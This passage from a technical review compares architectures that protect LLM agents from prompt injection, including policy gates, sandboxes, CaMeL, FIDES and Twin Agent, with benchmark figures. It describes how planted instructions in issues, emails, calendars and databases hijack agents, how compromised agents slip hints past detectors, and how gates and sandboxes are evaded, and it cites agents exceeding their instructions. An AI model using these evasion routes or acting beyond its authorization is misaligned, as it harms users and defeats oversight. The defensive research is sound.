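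In December 2025 the server began removing invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests by default, before the model reads them (GitHub, 2025). This makes it harder for an attacker to hide instructions from a person viewing the same page, but visible instructions still reach the model.

The same release added an optional Lockdown mode, which comes closest to addressing the actual problem. In public repositories, it withholds text written by anyone who lacks permission to change the code, such as the attacker in the demonstration. However, an agent in this mode cannot sort through bug reports from the public, which is one of the more useful jobs a project could give it.

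Since January 2026 the server has also hidden tools that the user's token does not permit (GitHub, 2026). This gives the model fewer useless options but does not reduce its authority, because GitHub would have refused those calls anyway. An older read-only setting does reduce it, by preventing the agent from making changes such as opening a pull request. About 17% of users turn this setting on, according to the MCP maintainers.

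Lockdown mode, which was meant to protect the model from strangers' instructions, also had a flaw. To decide whether to show a comment, the server checks the author's permissions on GitHub. When several people shared one server over the web, it ran these checks for everyone with the credentials of whoever had logged in first. NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026) records the flaw, which GitHub fixed in version 1.1.2.

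## Checking an agent's actions before they run

A tool server limits an agent to the operations its tools offer. Many coding agents and personal assistants have a much wider interface because they can run shell commands, and a single command can change or delete any file the user could. Two designs from 2026 place a checker between the planner and the operating system, and both assume that an attacker may control the planner.

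*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) divides the work among a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) puts the language model and the tools in separate processes and cites OpenSSH as the precedent. Jing and Fokou are independent researchers who each built and tested their own system.

Jing also tested a simpler defense, an instruction telling the model to seek approval before any dangerous action. Three models judged 150 cases five times each, and together permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. This figure overstates the failure because Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent running alone would approve its own request. A model that always asked for approval, as instructed, would therefore be scored as permitting every dangerous operation. The models' inconsistency is a clearer problem.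 Even at the setting meant to make output as repeatable as possible, their five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

### One action through four roles

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete an old report. The planner drafts the action and can submit it as a structured intent, a record with separate fields for the operation (from a fixed list), the full file path and any other arguments. The policy gate checks the record against a file of 17 rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" means that a person must approve the action within a time limit, or the gate refuses it.

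If the gate approves, the executor checks the approval again and deletes the report. The system records each step in a ledger, a log that it can add to but not rewrite, and the auditor reviews the ledger on a schedule. The agent cannot write to the gate, the policy or the ledger.

The planner is the worker here, and the gate and executor share the monitor's job. Jing takes this division from separation of duties, an old accounting rule that the employee who requests a payment may not also approve it. The auditor can only report a harmful action after it happens, and it needs a complete ledger to do so. In Jing's tests, the ledger lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did, until Jing added a lock.

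### Structured intents instead of shell text

Many different shell commands can do the same thing, so a gate that searches for dangerous text can miss an equivalent command. To be reliable, the gate would have to interpret every command exactly as the shell will. A structured intent separates the operation from the path, so the gate can compare each with its rules directly. Chromium's developers get a similar benefit from messages with precise types.

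*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states the benefit as a theorem. If the checker is correct, uses no language model and checks every action, the model's output cannot cause an action that is outside the fixed list or that the policy denies. The theorem does not show that the permitted actions are good.

Jing's deployed version still accepts shell text as well as structured intents, so an attacker who controls the planner can choose whichever is harder to check. Another test version accepted only structured intents, and 22.2% of the 18 attacks that applied to it succeeded. With so few attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 45%, so the evaluation gives little evidence of how much structured intents help.

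### Approvals that work once, for exact bytes

Some actions run a file that the agent has prepared. If the agent changes the file after the gate approves it, the executor runs something the gate never checked. Jing's first implementation had this time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw because an approval covered the action's description but not the file. In a test that actually ran the actions, two of seven attempts to change an approved action deleted a decoy file.

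The gate now records a hash of the file's contents when it approves the action. Both the gate and the executor compute the hash again before the file runs, so a file changed after approval no longer matches. After the fix, none of the seven attempts worked. In the main benchmark, the system blocked 90.3% of such changes with the executor's check, up from 61.3% without it.

If an approval remained valid after use, the agent could repeat the action, such as paying the same invoice twice. An earlier version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. The current version accepts each approval once and blocked all of them. The executor itself records each approval it uses, so a failure elsewhere cannot make the approval valid again. OpenSSH's once-only flag similarly limits a type of request to one use.

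*L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend their own software, has a similar rule. An agent that writes a program may not run it, and each approval covers only one exact version of the program. Such rules ensure the executor runs what the gate approved, but the gate can still approve a harmful file.

### What the 313 cases measured

Jing's benchmark has 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised attacks, 31 attempts to alter an action after approval or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Jing ran it on eight versions of the system, from one with no protection to the deployed configuration. The table shows five of these versions.

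| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design with all four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with the executor's check on file contents | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox (deployed) | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The attack figures exclude five disguised attacks that could not have run on any version, which leaves 117. Jing attributes the final drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, to the sandbox rather than the gate, and warns against crediting the whole reduction to the four roles. A sandbox limits what a command can do however the attacker words it, so it catches attacks that the gate's rules do not recognize.

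The sandbox also caused all the false denials. The gate allowed work in the computer's temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed changes only in the agent's working folder, so some approved tasks failed. Jing first counted 11 denials among the 54 normal tasks, then found that five were read-only operations that the evaluation had wrongly treated as writes. The remaining six give the false-denial rate of 11.1%.

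The 7.7% excludes the openly dangerous operations, for which the deployed version seems to have a false-allow rate of 23.0%, which matches 17 of the 74. Some of the 17 may be "ask" verdicts, which a person could have refused.

The benchmark exposed four defects in Jing's implementation that design review had missed. One defect made two kinds of structured intent fail every time, and in the totals those failures looked like extra strictness.

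### Matching totals, different cases

The 7.7% comes from a behavioral model, a program that predicts what the sandbox would do, rather than from running every case through the deployed system. To check the model, Jing ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real implementation. Of these, 66 gave a usable test of the sandbox, and five of those (7.6%) had an effect, almost the same rate as the model predicted.

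But the behavioral model also predicted that five of the 94 attacks would have an effect, and none of those five was among the five that did. On the 66 usable cases alone, it predicted a rate of 3.0%. It was right about 84 of the 94 attacks, none of which had an effect. Predicting that every attack would fail would have been right for 89.

The agreement between the two percentages therefore does not confirm the headline figure. The behavioral model could not identify which attacks would get through. A developer who used it to decide what to fix would have worked on five harmless cases and missed five real ones. The measured rate is better evidence, but with only 66 cases the true value could plausibly be from about 3% to 17%.

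Part of the disagreement arose because, in the behavioral model, a sandbox that blocks changes to a file also blocks its deletion, whereas the real sandbox restricted deletion less widely than writing. One of the five attacks used this gap to delete a file outside the working folder, and it was the only genuine sandbox escape among the 66. Three others deleted files inside the folder, and the fifth result was unclear because the agent had created files of its own.

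A separate comparison, which does not depend on the behavioral model, gives stronger evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing ran 88 attacks with the sandbox on and again with it off. Turning it off let 45 previously refused attacks run, and no attack that ran with the sandbox on was refused with it off.

### Parallax: OpenSSH's split applied to an agent

Fokou's main rule is that one system must reason about actions and another must execute them, with neither able to do both. Fokou cites the OpenSSH design of Provos and colleagues and says Parallax "applies the identical principle". The agent process corresponds to OpenSSH's worker because it handles text that an attacker may have written, and the engine process corresponds to the monitor.

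In OpenParallax, Fokou's implementation for personal computers, the agent process holds the conversation and calls the language model. It cannot open the user's files or run commands, and its only network connections are to the model's provider and the engine. The engine holds the tools and decides whether to run each call the agent proposes.

The two processes communicate through gRPC, a common system for sending requests between programs. OpenParallax's *gRPC API Reference* lists seven types of message the agent may send:

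- a report that it is ready
- a piece of the model's output
- a proposed tool call
- a request for more tool descriptions
- facts to save in long-term memory
- a finished response
- an error

Before running a tool call, the engine passes it to Shield, its validation layer. Fixed code first protects Shield's own files and settings. The call then goes through up to four stages of checks, with the more predictable methods applied earlier.

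| Stage | How it checks | Attacks blocked in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Compares the type of action and the file path with written rules | 43 |
| Classifier | Applies 37 patterns and a small trained model | 163 |
| Language model | Asks a separate model, which sees only the action | 73 |
| Person | Asks the user, and by default refuses after five minutes without an answer | 1 |

An error at any stage blocks the action. The engine also saves a copy of a file before changing or deleting it, so the user can undo a mistake Shield missed. These copies can't undo actions outside the computer, such as sending an email.

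### Testing Shield without a planner

Fokou first tried the attacks on agents with three language models, but all three refused to propose the harmful calls, so Shield had nothing to block. Fokou therefore bypassed the planner and sent prepared tool calls straight to Shield, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The main test used 280 harmful calls in nine categories and 50 ordinary ones.

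In the default configuration, Shield blocked 277 of the 280 harmful calls (98.9%) and none of the 50 ordinary ones. A stricter configuration blocked all the harmful calls but also 18 of the ordinary ones (36%). The trained classifier caused most of these false alarms. It had learned to recognize prompt injection in text, not harmful tool calls, so by default Shield sends seven types of action to the language model instead of the classifier.

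Fokou's first policy did worse, and Fokou added rules to close the gaps found in testing before reporting these results. The 98.9% therefore partly measures how well the rules fit these particular attacks. Jing finalized the benchmark before testing any version, but also repaired the system after finding defects. Neither rate shows how the system would do against attacks its author had not seen. The 50 ordinary calls are also a small sample, and could produce no errors even if the true false-alarm rate were as high as about 6%.

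Fokou says that the system should remain safe with only the policy and classifier, but the later stages blocked 74 of the 280 attacks. The counts by stage add up to 280, so they appear to come from the stricter configuration. The default configuration probably relies more on the language model.

### Comparing the request interfaces

Both interfaces are much broader than OpenSSH's. Jing's deployed version accepts any shell command. OpenParallax has seven types of message, but a tool call can request any of 67 actions, including shell commands, according to OpenParallax's *Changelog*. The model initially sees few tools and has to load others in groups, which Fokou presents as a form of least privilege. This gives the model fewer tools to misuse at any moment, but it restricts an attacker who controls the agent process less, because that process can request more groups.

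Both designs keep the policy out of the planner's reach, but both have had to handle state that could be forged. In Jing's system, this was the prepared file and the used approval. In OpenParallax, the agent process tests its own sandbox when it starts and reports the result to the engine. A compromised process could report a false result, but the test runs before the model has read anything. OpenParallax also labels sensitive data to keep it from leaving the computer. Since version 0.1.1, a tool call can include such a label, and the engine separately records the most sensitive level reached in each session. The engine's record is safer because it does not depend on what the agent sends.

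Neither Jing's rules nor Shield's checks take the user's purpose into account. In OpenParallax this is a choice, because the engine receives the user's messages before the agent does. Most executors don't have the user's own words. OpenParallax's engine does, but it never passes them to Shield's language model.

### Does a gate need to know what the user wanted?

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that existing designs confuse whether an action follows the rules with whether the user wanted it. A gate can determine whether an action follows the rules, for example by staying within a budget, and anyone can confirm the answer afterwards. It can only estimate whether the user wanted the action, because nobody can observe the user's intention directly, even later. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* adds that one of two identical actions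 can be legitimate and the other not, so a checker that sees only the action cannot tell them apart.

Fokou argues that Shield should judge the action and ignore the reasons for it, because a harmful deletion does the same damage whether it comes from an attacker or a model's mistake. Shield's language model also doesn't see the conversation, so an attacker can influence it only through the action itself. Fokou accepts that the model will sometimes misjudge an action when the right judgment depends on context, and attributes all three missed attacks to this.

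This is convincing for actions that almost no user would want, such as publishing a private key, but much less convincing for ordinary actions such as issuing a refund, which may be correct or may be theft, depending on who asked for it.

Jing makes a more modest claim about the gate. Fixed rules take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they cover only the cases someone can list in advance. Jing suggests that a language model could judge questions of context, with the rules overriding the model on everything they cover, but has not tested this combination.

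Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The classifier is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

A classifier that sees the user's words can still misjudge what the user meant. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

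Users also seldom state the limits of a task. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in three widely used coding agents and found that they approved 54–93% of actions the user had not authorized. It attributes these errors partly to requests that state a goal but not which actions are allowed. Fixed rules have the same problem. As *Agenra* (2026) points out, a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy.

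*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests that the system could propose limits in plain language for the user to approve, narrow or reject. This would give the gate a policy for that task but create more work for the user. Nobody has yet shown how to guarantee that the enforced rules match what the user approved.

Jing and Fokou both leave some decisions to a person, who knows what the user wanted if that person is the user. But people often approve without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval prompts. Only 13.6% refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they had no real files at risk. Still,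 Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, so Jing's assumption that every "ask" ends in approval is closer to ordinary practice than it first appears.

Bhatia and Neuman recommend reporting a pass or fail for the rules separately from an estimate, marked as uncertain, of whether the user wanted the action. The harder an action is to undo, the more confidence the system should require before running it.

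Bhatia and Neuman also point out that a refusal can harm the user. In their example, an agent pays a deposit to reserve an apartment, and the letting agency's own agent then demands the user's full bank history. A monitor correctly stops the process, but the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy. They want the system to offer the user that choice before it stops.

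## Separating the planner from untrusted text

Jing's gate and Fokou's engine judge an action after the planner has proposed it. Other designs start earlier and keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. A planner that never reads an attacker's email cannot follow the instructions in it. But an agent usually has to use some information from the email in its actions, and an attacker can try to exploit whatever gets through.

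### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an early design of this kind, which splits an assistant into two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests, plans and calls tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and anything else an attacker might have written, and has no tools. Willison expects that the quarantined model could "go rogue at any moment", much as OpenSSH's designers assume that an attacker controls the worker.

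Ordinary software, called the controller, passes messages between the two models. Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores the text under a name such as VAR1 and returns only the name to the privileged model. The privileged model then sends a request to summarize VAR1, and the controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

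These names are opaque references, like the random numbers that Privtrans uses to protect values from its untrusted worker, but Willison's controller uses the names to protect a trusted model from the values. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to sort text into fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it on.

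In most agents, the planner reads untrusted text, which makes it the worker. In this design, a quarantined model reads that text instead, so it is the worker and the planner is trusted. The request interface then consists of the answers the quarantined model may return.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that exposes the privileged model to untrusted text would undo the protection. The user also reads the summary, which could contain text meant to persuade them to do something harmful. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) adds that the design suits only a limited range of tasks, because the privileged model cannot read the values it handles and so cannot, for instance, decide what to do next based on the contents of an email.

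### CaMeL: a plan written as code

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a more basic flaw in 2025, which Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans this correctly without seeing the notes, and the quarantined model extracts the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the controller then sends the document there because nothing in the dual-model design checks the address.

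CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti and colleagues built, keeps the two models and adds a check on the data:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program, calling the tools and the quarantined model where the program says to.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels.
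4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with a security policy.

CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they describe a piece of data and are not tickets of the kind Hardy proposed.

Willison works through a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The plan has three calls, which fetch the email, use the quarantined model to extract Bob's address, and send the reminder. The planner writes the reminder's subject and text, so those are trusted. The interpreter marks the email and the address extracted from it as untrusted. The extraction call requires an answer in the form of an email address, so the quarantined model cannot return a paragraph of instructions.

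The policy requires a trusted recipient for the last call. If the address is already trusted under the user's policy, the interpreter sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user. An attacker who wrote the email could still supply their own address, but the policy would now stop the call. The attacker could not add a fourth call, whatever the policy, because the planner had finished the program before the interpreter fetched the email.

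The split also helps privacy. The company that runs the privileged model never sees the user's emails, and a smaller quarantined model might run on the user's own computer.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark in which agents do office work, banking, travel booking and Slack messaging in simulated accounts. It has 97 ordinary tasks, and attackers' instructions appear in the tool results. Its main measures are the share of tasks an agent completes when nobody attacks, the share it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

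Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's claim that the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Three groups have since run CaMeL on that benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) used all of it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) used the banking tasks, three times each, with CaMeL's policies off and then on.

| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
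|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 29 of 97 (29.9%) | 0 of 629 |
| Hu, Jacob and colleagues, all tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
| The same, policies on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 4 of 382 |
| The same, policies on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |

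The reruns support the security claim. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's own evaluation recorded two successful attacks, but neither is strong evidence against it. In one, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a document specified, a case CaMeL does not claim to make safe. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark wrongly scored the quotation as a successful attack.

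In tests by Hu, Jacob and colleagues, CaMeL completed half as many tasks as an undefended agent, which completed 61.9%. They say the original CaMeL paper reported about 35%, and that their figure for CaMeL is lower because they allowed the planner three attempts at a working program instead of ten. All three groups were comparing CaMeL with their own designs, so they had little reason to make it perform as well as it could.

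Part of the loss arises because the planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, so it needs an exact description of the format. The loss is smaller with better models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) used the AssetOpsBench benchmark to test teams of agents that each ran CaMeL without policies. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest.

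The policies cause a further loss that a better planner may not recover. Both models in the banking test completed 18 of 48 runs with policies on, which suggests that the policies set the limit. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and then make a payment or change based on it. A policy that keeps untrusted data out of payments has to block these actions, however good the plan is.

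Garby and colleagues relax this restriction in their agent, Randori. Before reading anything, the planner can mark particular untrusted values as acceptable in a sensitive call. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with its checks on, twice as many as CaMeL. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user asked the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the exception, the attack fails, but the agent also can't make the payment when the file is genuine.

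### How much of the protection comes from the plan?

Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack by whether the plan for the user's task would include what the attack needed. In 97, the attack needed a tool or a file that the plan would never include, so fixing the plan in advance should defeat it without any labels. In the other 47, the plan already contained what the attacker needed.

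Two attacks of the first kind still succeeded with policies off. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The program was fixed, but the untrusted text in the file determined which branches ran.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier evaluations concentrated on attacks that add actions the user never wanted. Few test whether an attacker can corrupt the data inside a legitimate action, which the labels are meant to prevent. The low attack rates with policies off may therefore understate how much labels add.

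AgentDojo may also make defenses look more practical than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defenses on its own, more dynamic tasks. Under attack, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed about half the tasks on both benchmarks. Most defended agents also completed more than half the tasks on AgentDojo, but on the new tasks, the defended GPT-4o agents completed far fewer than the undefended one.

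### False values in a correct plan

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what an attacker can still do when the plan is fixed. A user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan reads the calendar and sends one email to the boss's address. An attacker who can add a calendar entry cannot change the recipient or add another email, but can change the email's contents.

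Control-flow integrity means that the agent takes only the actions in the approved plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) defines data-flow integrity as the further requirement that the outcome be one the user authorized, even when untrusted data affects the arguments or the choice of branch. CaMeL's structure guarantees control-flow integrity, but its data-flow integrity depends on policies that somebody has to write and maintain.

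A label also records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. In Willison's example, if the email gives the address of a different colleague whom the policy trusts, every check passes and the reminder goes to the wrong person. If the address is unknown, the user has to decide whether to send the reminder, and may approve it without reading it.

Plans with many branches give an attacker more ways to misdirect the agent. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner has to include steps in advance for pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks, so an average plan has 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches on AgentDojo. A misleading image can cause the quarantined model to report something false and send the agent down a harmful branch that the planner wrote for another purpose. Policies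 are little help because the same click action might log in or delete a file. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

The interpreter's tracking has gaps as well. Garby and colleagues found that some information about secret values can pass through a program's branches without a label. CaMeL also resets the labels when it retries a failed program, although the planner has received an error message that may depend on untrusted data. CaMeL censors these messages, but there is no proof that this is enough. Garby and colleagues therefore run the whole agent, including retries, inside an interpreter whose tracking has a computer-checked proof of soundness.

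### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator never read the database's contents, but its program inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its planner read text that an attacker had planted in the database, and the agent sent the data to an outsider.

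Every agent had followed its own plan, but the summary lost its label when one agent passed it to the next, and the receiving agent treated untrusted data as a trusted instruction. Willison had warned in 2023 against feeding one model's output into another for much the same reason.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving requests between agents two fields, one for instructions and one for values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The values keep their labels, and the receiving planner sees only their names. Averaged over five models, attacks in a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0% with the fix. The last improvement is small, but without it an attacker could still take over a planner that was supposed to be protected.

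### Yes-or-no answers

CaMeL's planner writes its whole plan in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers. The FIDES planner chooses one action at a time and can use a little information from untrusted text. FIDES shows the planner any result that is as trustworthy as what the planner has already read, and stores the rest in variables.

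FIDES also labels data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that combines them. If either source is untrusted, so is the combination. One policy allows an action with consequences only when trusted data led to it, and another allows data to be sent only to people who may read it. Developers can loosen the first policy for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message.

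Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A planner that sees only variable names cannot determine whether to create the event. FIDES lets the planner send the quarantined model a query whose answer must be yes or no, and read the answer. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. A hostile email could still cause a false calendar event, but a single "yes" cannot carry an instruction to delete files.

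The label includes the type of the answer, so a policy can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from a list of *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, or three bits for eight options. The bits add up over repeated questions. The number of bits also doesn't measure how much harm a false answer could do, since a false "yes" to "Has this customer paid?" could release an expensive order.

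Garby and colleagues object that when FIDES lets such an answer through, a reviewer cannot tell from the run whether it was harmless or a leak. FIDES also does not stop an observer from inferring information from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would rule out too many useful actions.

In tests of FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, no attack truly succeeded when policies were on. This held even for an ordinary agent that reads everything, because the policies blocked its calls once it had read untrusted text. The agents differed in how much work they could still do.

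| Tasks completed without an attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES outperformed the ordinary agent with policies in every area except travel, where the policies rarely blocked anything and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's travel score rose to 68%. But these tests left out the restricted answers, since few AgentDojo tasks need them. The tests are therefore evidence for hiding untrusted results, but they don't measure how safe or useful the yes-or-no channel is.

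### The practical case for planning first

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a guide for developers, recommends writing the plan in advance for predictability and cost as well as security. A person can inspect the complete plan before the agent acts, and can later compare it with what the agent did. The expensive model may run only once, while cheaper models or ordinary code carry out the steps. An agent that decides one step at a time calls the expensive model at every step, and can get stuck repeating a failed action.

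Del Rosario and colleagues do not treat the plan as sufficient protection. If an agent's plan is to summarize a company report from the web and email it to the chief executive, whoever controls the website can put a phishing message in that email. They therefore recommend validating data between steps, asking a person to approve risky actions, and giving the executor only the tools the current step needs.

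A fixed plan is a handicap if it turns out to be wrong, so one proposal is to let the planner revise it when a step fails. This weakens the security argument, because a planner that reads a failed step's output to revise the plan may be reading the attacker's text, and the new plan no longer has the old one's protection. Whoever adds re-planning has to decide what the planner may learn about the failure.

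### Twin Agent: a short hint at each step

Hu, Jacob and colleagues argue that fixed plans work poorly for long tasks such as software engineering. A programmer fixing a bug reads some code, runs a test, sees it fail and changes their mind about the cause, and nobody can write that sequence down in advance. Yes-or-no answers do not help much, because the designer would have to guess which questions will matter.

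Twin Agent has two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads everything, including untrusted text, but cannot act. The Safe Agent takes the actions without reading the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 characters, or 200 on AgentDojo. The Safe Agent already has most of the information it needs, so the hint only has to supply what is missing for the next decision. Another model checks each hint for signs of prompt injection and blocks suspicious ones.

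The planner therefore reads free text that an attacker may have influenced, which Willison's design forbids. Hu, Jacob and colleagues justify this by observing that attacks that still work on the strongest current models tend to be long. A malicious hint would have to be short, evade the detector and still manipulate the Safe Agent.

A test of this separation used 232 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real programming problems, with added instructions to create or delete a file. The Safe Agent could read and change the code but could not see the bug report.

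| Test | Agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reports, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two agents, no hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

Twin Agent matched the undefended agent's overall usefulness on both benchmarks, though it completed only 66.7% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks, compared with the undefended agent's 90.5%. It cost about twice as much to run on the bug reports. The version without hints is a weak comparison because it gave the agent that could edit the code no information about what was wrong with it, and so completed no tasks. Hu, Jacob and colleagues did not run CaMeL on the bug reports, so their argument against fixed plans there is persuasive but untested.

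The results were less reassuring on a second set of 60 business tasks. Twin Agent reduced the attack success rate from 10.0% to 3.3% with GPT-5.2 and from 26.7% to 3.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but two attacks still succeeded with each model.

Hu, Jacob and colleagues also attacked the design using knowledge of how it works. As expected, they took over the Explore Agent every time, and they made it forward prepared hints. At least one hint passed the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 (4.7% of the total). When they ran those 11 tasks five more times each, none of the attacks worked, so success seems to depend partly on luck. An attacker who can file many bug reports could still succeed, because at 4.7% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 62% of the time.

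The tests also don't measure some dangers. The Safe Agent reads the project's code and the output of its own commands, so it is protected only if no attacker has planted text there. An attacker might also prefer a hint that recommends a plausible but insecure repair to one that gets a file deleted, and the benchmark would not count the insecure repair as an attack. Hu, Jacob and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and say that stronger attacks might defeat the design.

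### How wide should the channel be?

The designs differ in how much the planner can learn from untrusted text.

| Design | What reaches the planner | What a hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-model proposal | Names of stored values, or a category from a fixed list | Put a false value in any argument that uses untrusted data |
| CaMeL | Names in the plan, and censored error messages if a program fails | Supply false values that the policy accepts, or choose among planned branches |
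| FIDES with restricted answers | Yes or no, or a choice from a list | Also cause a wrong decision about the next step |
| Twin Agent | A short hint at each step | Also suggest any action, which the planner may refuse |

A 100-character hint using 95 printable characters could carry up to about 657 bits, compared with at most one bit for a yes-or-no answer. When Hu, Jacob and colleagues varied the limit between 50 and 200 characters, longer hints helped the agent complete more tasks but also helped attackers, although they measured usefulness on only 20 tasks.

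Twin Agent also offers a different kind of assurance from CaMeL. CaMeL's planner never reads the emails, so instructions in them cannot affect it, provided the interpreter works as intended. Twin Agent's safety depends on how well a particular model resists short attacks, which could change with the next model or the next attack. For a routine job such as paying regular suppliers, a developer can foresee the steps and has little reason to accept that risk. Debugging requires the planner to learn something from the untrusted text, so a short hint and a sandbox that limits the damage may be the best choice available.

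The width of the channel matters most when the attacker wants to give the planner new instructions, and much less when the attacker only wants to change one value. A bank account number fits easily into a 100-character hint, and CaMeL can pass one to a payment tool without the planner seeing it. To stop a payment to the attacker's account, the executor needs a rule about the account, such as ScopeGate's list of approved accounts.
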